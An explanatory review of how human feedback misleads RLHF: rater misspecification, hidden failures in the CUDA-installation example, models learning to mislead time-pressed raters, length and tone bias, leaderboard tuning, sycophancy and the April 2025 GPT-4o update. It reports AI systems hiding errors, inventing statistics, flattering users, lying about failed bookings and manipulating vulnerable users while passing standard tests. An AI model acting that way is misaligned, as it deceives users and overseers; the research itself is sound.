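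The reward-maximizing programs could learn the task. Ho and colleagues' simulated teachers, which gave a large reward for entering the house and punished walking backward, successfully taught all six. The problem was that the programs didn't use people's feedback the way people meant it. People also seem to expect feedback to be interpreted by its intended meaning when they are the ones receiving it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

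A chatbot in standard RLHF gets one score for a complete response, so it can't collect extra reward by repeating steps, as the dog did by running laps. The danger is more direct for agents that get a score after every step of a long task.

### Feedback that depends on how the learner was doing

One response is to design the learner around how people actually give feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a dog that was already bad, mediocre or good at a similar task. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good. People were grading improvement, so no fixed score for that step could describe their feedback.

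MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking it − average value of what the learner does now

Take three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner always takes the worst one, the middle one has an advantage of +5. Once the learner always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is −5. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly:

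change in parameters ∝ feedback × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

COACH never adds up future feedback, so it gains nothing from loops. If the feedback equals the advantage, the update follows the slope of the learner's long-run value, and MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that it converges to a local optimum. They also used COACH to train five behaviors on a physical robot.

Reading feedback as the advantage is better, but people don't follow that exactly either. The advantage of a correct step falls to zero once the learner always takes it, yet Ho's participants were still rewarding correct steps after seven days of perfect performance. That does little harm, since praising what the learner already does every time barely changes the policy. Feedback from the people who rewarded any step along the path is a bigger problem, because COACH would strengthen the backward steps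 too. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback is the advantage. It also proves that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for advantage feedback and for two other kinds.

Preference comparisons largely avoid the moving baseline. The rater sees both responses at once, so the model's earlier performance affects the judgment less.

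### How wrong can the model of the rater be?

No model of human judgment will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic and one optimistic result on this question for learning from demonstrations, where people perform the task themselves.

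The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the position of a slider. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behavior is as close as you like to the learner's model, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. In the paper's example, a person wants the slider near 0 but is oddly prone to choosing positions in one extremely narrow band near 1. The learner observes a single choice in that band and infers that the person wants the slider near 1.

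This is less alarming than it sounds, because the person stays close to the model only if they rarely choose actions in the band. If the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model is 0.01 nats and the band is a billion times as attractive as the model predicts, the person chooses an action in it about once in 2,000 choices. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and that the observed actions may not be typical of the person.

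For the optimistic theorem, they assume that the log-probability of each action curves downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters move in any direction. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

The proof is short when data is unlimited. The learner picks the parameters that fit best, so they fit at least as well as the true ones. No parameters can fit better than the actual distribution of the person's behavior, so the improvement over the true parameters is at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, parameters at distance d from the best fit must fit worse by at least c × d²/2. If the true parameters are at distance d, then c × d²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

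A small error in the model of how raters choose is fairly safe for close calls but can badly distort the size of large reward differences. This is because the curvature of the log-likelihood in the Bradley–Terry formula is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first response, and it almost vanishes when raters nearly always agree. Suppose the true gap in reward implies a 50% choice but raters pick one response 58.4% of the time. The KL divergence between the actual and implied choices is about 0.014 nats, and the learned gap is off by 0.34. If the true gap implies 99.9% but raters make a few slips and pick the better response 99% of the time, the divergence is the same but the learned gap is off by 2.3.

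Hong and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the optimistic theorem. They simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too much about the near future, and errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the learner's model of the person was nearly right. They also collected demonstrations of a moon-landing game from ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward steadily improved as the learner's model moved from a near-perfect player toward one trained to imitate these people. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct model, which a developer wouldn't have.

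The results are worse when the learner assumes the wrong kind of human error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming simple random error when people have some other bias harmed learning much more than the bias itself did. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The learner assumes the person saw both, and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

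### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot infer both a person's biases and their values from the same behavior without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Someone who always eats chocolate, for example, may love it and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible.

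Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a learner pick the right one. If a planner and a reward explain the behavior, then so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic account of human values and biases would be more complicated than these. They add that without further assumptions, a learner can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

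People infer each other's preferences all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behavior alone. RLHF also relies on such an assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry formula, that raters tend to choose what they value. Choices alone can't confirm this, because reversing the sign of every reward and assuming that raters tend to pick the worse response gives identical predictions. The assumption is surely right in general, but it causes trouble on particular kinds of question where it is wrong.

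### Errors that more labels can't fix

Suppose raters pick the warmer of two medical answers over the blunter one 60% of the time. Perhaps the warmer answer is better and raters are right 60% of the time. Or the blunter answer is better and raters are right only 40% of the time, maybe because they can't check the medicine. (The 60% could also be a split between people who want different things.) The first two explanations predict exactly the same labels. In the language of Bradley–Terry,

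observed log-odds = difference in true value + bias

The observed figure of 0.41 could be a true value of 0.41 with no rater bias, or a true value of −0.39 plus a bias of 0.80. Collecting more labels measures the sum more precisely but doesn't show how it divides. Developers could easily subtract the bias if they knew that raters overrate warmth by 0.80, but they can't correct for it when they don't know even its direction.

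A Bayesian who considers both explanations is safe but learns nothing about which is true. If it starts out 70% confident in the first, it is still 70% confident after a million labels. A learner that assumes raters lean the right way does worse. Say it goes with the majority of independent labels, and the blunter answer is in fact better:

| Labels | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|
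| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

Each extra pair of labels makes the mistake more certain. With honest raters who are right 60% of the time, the same numbers of labels would give 60%, 75% and 98%.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to turn this kind of problem into a theorem. A fraction α of prompts are "hard", and there are two possible worlds, which disagree about the better action on those prompts. In one world, labels favor the truly better action with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. If γ is the value at stake, then for any learner with n queries, the expected loss in the less favorable world is at least

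(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

The gap shrinks quickly as the number of queries grows, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.17γ after 100 queries and 0.004γ after 1,000. Gaikwad also argues that a learner that can tell which prompts are hard could identify the right world with a limited number of queries by taking a majority vote on those prompts.

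A learner can receive the same feedback in two worlds where different actions are better. Suppose a hard prompt has two actions, A and B, and A is better in the first world while B is better in the second. With ε = 0.1, the labels are correct 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, so A is labeled better 60% of the time in both. The same happens in the simulation Gaikwad describes, where the second world reverses the better action on every hard prompt.

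A learner could tell the worlds apart only if each label also showed whether it favored the truly better action, which would require someone to know the right answer already. With choices alone, the shrinking bound is still true but far too weak. Any action on a hard prompt is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the losses in the two worlds add up to at least γ. A learner that can't tell the worlds apart must therefore lose at least γ/2 in one of them, however many queries it makes. The majority vote doesn't work either, because even if the learner knows which prompts are hard, it still doesn't know which way the raters lean on them.

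Gaikwad's exponential formula fits a different case, in which raters favor the right answer more often than not in both worlds and the hard prompts are merely rare. More labels help in that case, as they would with any noisy but honest rater.

When labels can't show whether raters tend to favor the right answers to hard prompts, experts can establish the right answers to some of those prompts. The learner can then compare the raters' choices with those answers, and Gaikwad's majority vote becomes valid. At ε = 0.1, about 230 checked comparisons are enough to bring the expected loss below 1% of γ, provided that the raters' bias is in the same direction on all the hard prompts.

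## Raters who cannot check what they judge

Many raters can't see the evidence they need to judge a response properly. Someone rating a coding assistant may read its summary of the work without opening the files. Someone comparing two answers about a long report may not have time to read the report. They then reward the response that looks more successful. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the missing evidence makes most raters err in the same direction.

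*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF with an agent that has full information and a rater who sees only part of what happens, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each attempt looks to the rater, and so trains the agent to produce attempts that look good.

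### Hidden failures and needless proof

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, software that needs the driver to work. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also hide error messages, which the rater dislikes, so a hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one. But if the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

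The table gives each policy's true average value and the average value the rater perceives. In the first case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Case 1: true value | Case 1: value to the rater | Case 2: true value | Case 2: value to the rater |
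|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater, so RLHF selects a policy that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and that the rater overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. With these rewards, hiding errors looks better until the rater's suspicion passes 83%.

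More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, as in the second case. The agent should stop after installing the driver, because installing CUDA will almost certainly fail. But a suspicious rater mistakes the silent log left by stopping for a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt CUDA in a way that will probably fail where the rater can see it. This is called overjustification. The trained policy is worse than the best policy, but the rater underestimates it by less. In a milder version, an assistant gives the user excessively detailed logs to prove that a routine job went well.

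The paper's main theorem is that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The reason is simple:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that RLHF picks looks better to the rater than the truly best policy, but its true value is lower. The rater must therefore either overestimate it more than the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It follows almost from arithmetic alone, and it doesn't show how bad the result will be. In the table, hiding errors loses 0.5 points and the needless attempt loses 3.5.

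The damage depends on raters having mistaken beliefs about the policy they are judging. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a log with no mention of CUDA always means a failure, and a rater who knew this would not be misled. Lang and colleagues note that if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values would be equal. In practice, raters have often finished their work before training changes the policy, and the reward model still reflects their old beliefs.

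### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in human raters, who judged answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after PPO. Thirty-five raters answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and they could see the model's choice and its argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

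For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. For the programming problems, they used a stand-in for raters' verdicts that scored a program 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. Raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, and the stand-in's scores correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

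| Source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. For programs, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

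Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so their errors did not come from a lack of effort. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a rater wrote. Its wrong answers to questions about passages contained invented statistics or selective quotations. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, so PPO itself did not cause the problem.

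The weakest part of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is its description of the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task was given the passage. The model being trained was given only the opening, which didn't contain enough information to answer the question in nearly nine cases out of ten. Because that model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model had no way to check its answers, training could improve little besides how convincing they sounded.

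Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version. With the original setup, accuracy fell as reward rose. With full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose above 70%, against 50% for guessing. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50% but no longer fell, so the original decline depended partly on the older model or the prompt. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text.

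Most developers would restore the missing passage if they noticed the omission, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The omission could be defended as an imitation of a rater with no time to read the passage, which is close to the situation in Lang and colleagues' theory. Even without that defense, the experiment supports the narrower and fairly worrying conclusion that a model trained on a reward computed without the evidence became more convincing to people who had the evidence but little time to use it.

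### Longer and more assertive answers

When checking an answer is slow, raters can judge it by features they notice immediately, such as length and tone. A reward model can also learn to reward length when raters actually liked something else that longer answers also had, such as cited sources.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how large this effect can be for response length. They ran PPO on 7B models with three sets of preferences, only one of which came from human labelers.

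| Preferences | Average tokens before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange (upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Models rewarded only for approaching a target length did about as well as models trained on a real reward model. However, language models judged these comparisons, and they may also favor long answers.

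Length-only training added more than padding to the answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

The labels in all three datasets favored longer answers only slightly. The reward models exaggerated this tendency, and on WebGPT the correlation between length and learned reward reached 0.72.

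Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that tone also misled raters. They used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the careful check found fewer in the cautious answers. In another experiment, a refusal lowered an answer's overall rating much more than a factual error did.

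Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. The error counts are better evidence because Hosking and colleagues set the tone on purpose. Training on such judgments can reward a confident mistake over a hesitant one, which may be one reason some models become overconfident.

### Style and tuning for public votes

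These experiments used models from 2023. Newer data comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Its operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 of the site's votes on 116 models. They allowed for which model wrote each answer and estimated the role of formatting, length and language together. Take two answers that are otherwise evenly matched, and put one of them a standard deviation ahead on a single feature. Its chance of winning would be:

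- 53.9% if it has the more varied vocabulary
- 52.6% if it has more bold text
- 52.0% if it is longer

These advantages are small but vary a lot. Among shorter answers, the figure for length rose to 59%, perhaps because short answers are more likely to leave something out. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% after several. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference doesn't prove that longer contact makes them harder to impress.

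Small advantages can still reorder a ranking when models are close together. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while its GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Adjusting the ranking for style did not make it agree better with tests of ability, though it should have if style merely distracted voters. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the ranking from raw votes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the index. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference well within the noise, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Better models may also format their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, since neither is a definitive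 measure of quality.

Developers can also tune a model for the voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When that data went from zero to 70% of the training mix, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts from the same site, with a language model as judge, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better at anything else.

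Some companies also gained by selection, because the site let them test private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants that Meta tested in one month before releasing Llama 4. This selection is best-of-N with whole models instead of responses. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high.

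So tuning for votes can clearly improve a model's ranking, but there is less evidence that it does so without improving quality. A correlation of 0.72 means that raw votes still carry a good deal of information about ability. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, a reward model trained on public votes improved accuracy once it was given the passage.

### Which remedies work?

The best-supported approach is to give both the reward model and the trained model the relevant evidence. In that rerun, providing the full passages raised accuracy from near chance to more than 70%, with everything else the same. It is still unknown whether people would also judge the resulting answers more accurately.

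More time might help raters, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits. Their first reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. This isn't a fair test of extra time, because the reward model couldn't see the passage. Tools aren't enough by themselves, since raters who could run the programs still accepted 48% of the wrong ones after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues suggest helping raters with AI critiques and debates between models, but point out that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

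Lang and colleagues tried building the rater's limited view into the reward model, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four cases where standard RLHF failed, their method produced the best policy three times, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first case in the CUDA table. There, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons can't show how the rater values each outcome. Nobody knows real raters' beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when the comparisons contain enough information, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

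Length is easier to control, though doing so sometimes makes the results worse. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer had an advantage. This removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Augmenting the training data worked better, cutting the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time. On the synthetic dataset, however, they chose the answers from the rescaled model only 41% of the time.

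Clearer instructions may also keep raters from favoring longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every preference. They chose the longer answer only 51% of the time. But the answers were already short, and there was no comparison group without the criteria.

Raters can also correct what a model infers about their reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, showed people the preferences that a model had inferred from their choices and let them edit the list. The edits improved predictions of their other choices in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, with about 450 people each. Such edits could keep a reward model from rewarding long answers when raters liked the sources in them, not the length, but they can't reveal an error that the rater never noticed.

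## Raters who reward agreement

A rater can see at once whether a response agrees with the user, even without knowing whether the user is right. If raters reward agreement for its own sake, training on their choices should make a model sycophantic. But because users are often right, a preference for agreeable responses is only a problem if it persists when the user is wrong.

### What raters and reward models prefer

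In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found four kinds of sycophancy. The assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it or had written it. They answered less accurately when the user suggested a wrong answer, and they repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. They also abandoned correct answers when users expressed doubt, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

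Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this by analyzing 15,000 human comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the rater's choice correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

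No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can magnify small effects. If agreeing responses beat otherwise equal ones 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives them 0.24 more reward. At a β of 10, this multiplies the odds of agreement by 11, which would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 83%. In practice, truthfulness also earns reward, which favors disagreement when the user is wrong.

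Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two kinds of agreement. For three sets of human comparisons, they used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

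| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is therefore legitimate. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is much more worrying, because voters favored the response that wrongly sided with the user. Even the legitimate preference could cause trouble, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement even when a claim is invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the human data.

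Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This was a hard test, because the correction gave no reasons and the agreeing response was the one that a similar reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

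Crowdworkers, too, mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from the difficulty of checking than from a wish to please anyone.

This reward model's effect on sycophancy depended on the method and starting point. Best-of-N made the model less likely to follow a wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its praise to their wishes. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which became the center of a dispute three years later.

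### From raters' bias to a tilted reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly which bias in raters' choices makes a reward model favor agreement. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the base policy's responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. A mixed pair has one of each. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of log( P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred) )

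If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm for each pair is the difference in reward between the two responses. B is then the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. By the covariance rule, a little training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt if B is positive and less sycophantic if B is negative.

B is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. A few corrections that nearly everybody prefers can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, outstanding correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so training will reduce agreement.

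Real choices won't fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.05, an average error of one percentage point could cancel a bias of up to 0.21. That is nearly the whole effect of a feature that wins 56% of the time, so the theorem guarantees little when the bias is mild.

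Raters might favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, since voters there judge answers to their own questions. But the three datasets in the table also differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so comparing them doesn't really test the conjecture.

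To measure how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to questions from public tests. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. No raters took part. The model was also told whether to agree or correct, so responses written without that instruction might give a different figure.

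The reward therefore favored the truth on the other 60–70% of prompts. But a minority of prompts can still make a model more sycophantic overall. If agreement rose by 20 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 5 points on the rest, average agreement would rise by almost 4 points.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the reward gap, measured on one model's responses, and ran best-of-N on another model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The theory more or less guarantees this when both steps use the same responses, so the useful finding is that the sign measured on one model predicted the direction of change in another.

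*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the bias more directly by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models had judged correctly. The models switched to the wrong answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and test. The model that switched 12% of the time on one test did so on half of the arithmetic problems. Developers who choose a public reward model by its overall accuracy could easily pick one that is strongly biased toward users' mistakes.

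### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

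OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account published on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the company trains on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

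Suppose the covariance between agreement and reward is −0.10 for the main signal and +0.15 for thumbs. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined covariance is −0.05, and training makes the model less sycophantic. Changing to equal weights raises it to +0.025, so training makes the model more sycophantic even though neither signal has changed. The thumbs data may still be useful for catching bad answers.

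Two kinds of test failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These results looked good too, but if users approve of flattery, a test that counts approval will record flattery as an improvement. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both the training and this test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

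Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when the numbers looked good, and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

The episode is good evidence that feedback from real users can help make a model worse, but it doesn't show how much thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and didn't publish results for a version without the new signal. Memory may also have contributed, since personal information can increase sycophancy without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of an invented user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all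 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They simulated the users with language models, because an experiment on real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They repeatedly collected conversations, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which needs only individual responses marked good or bad, not comparisons between responses.

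Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behavior that its safety training had almost entirely prevented. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it said the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

Williams and colleagues had set up the simulated users to reward such answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give them. The more important experiment mixed a few of these users with a large majority who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the background information in their prompts and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. We would expect this if training can treat each prompt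 separately. The majority's feedback doesn't prevent it, because the model can give each group the answers that group rewards.

A model like this is hard to catch with ordinary tests. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the test scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some cases. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

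Paid raters are a safer source of feedback than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in their prompts and, increasingly, through stored memories, which a model trained on their feedback could learn to exploit.

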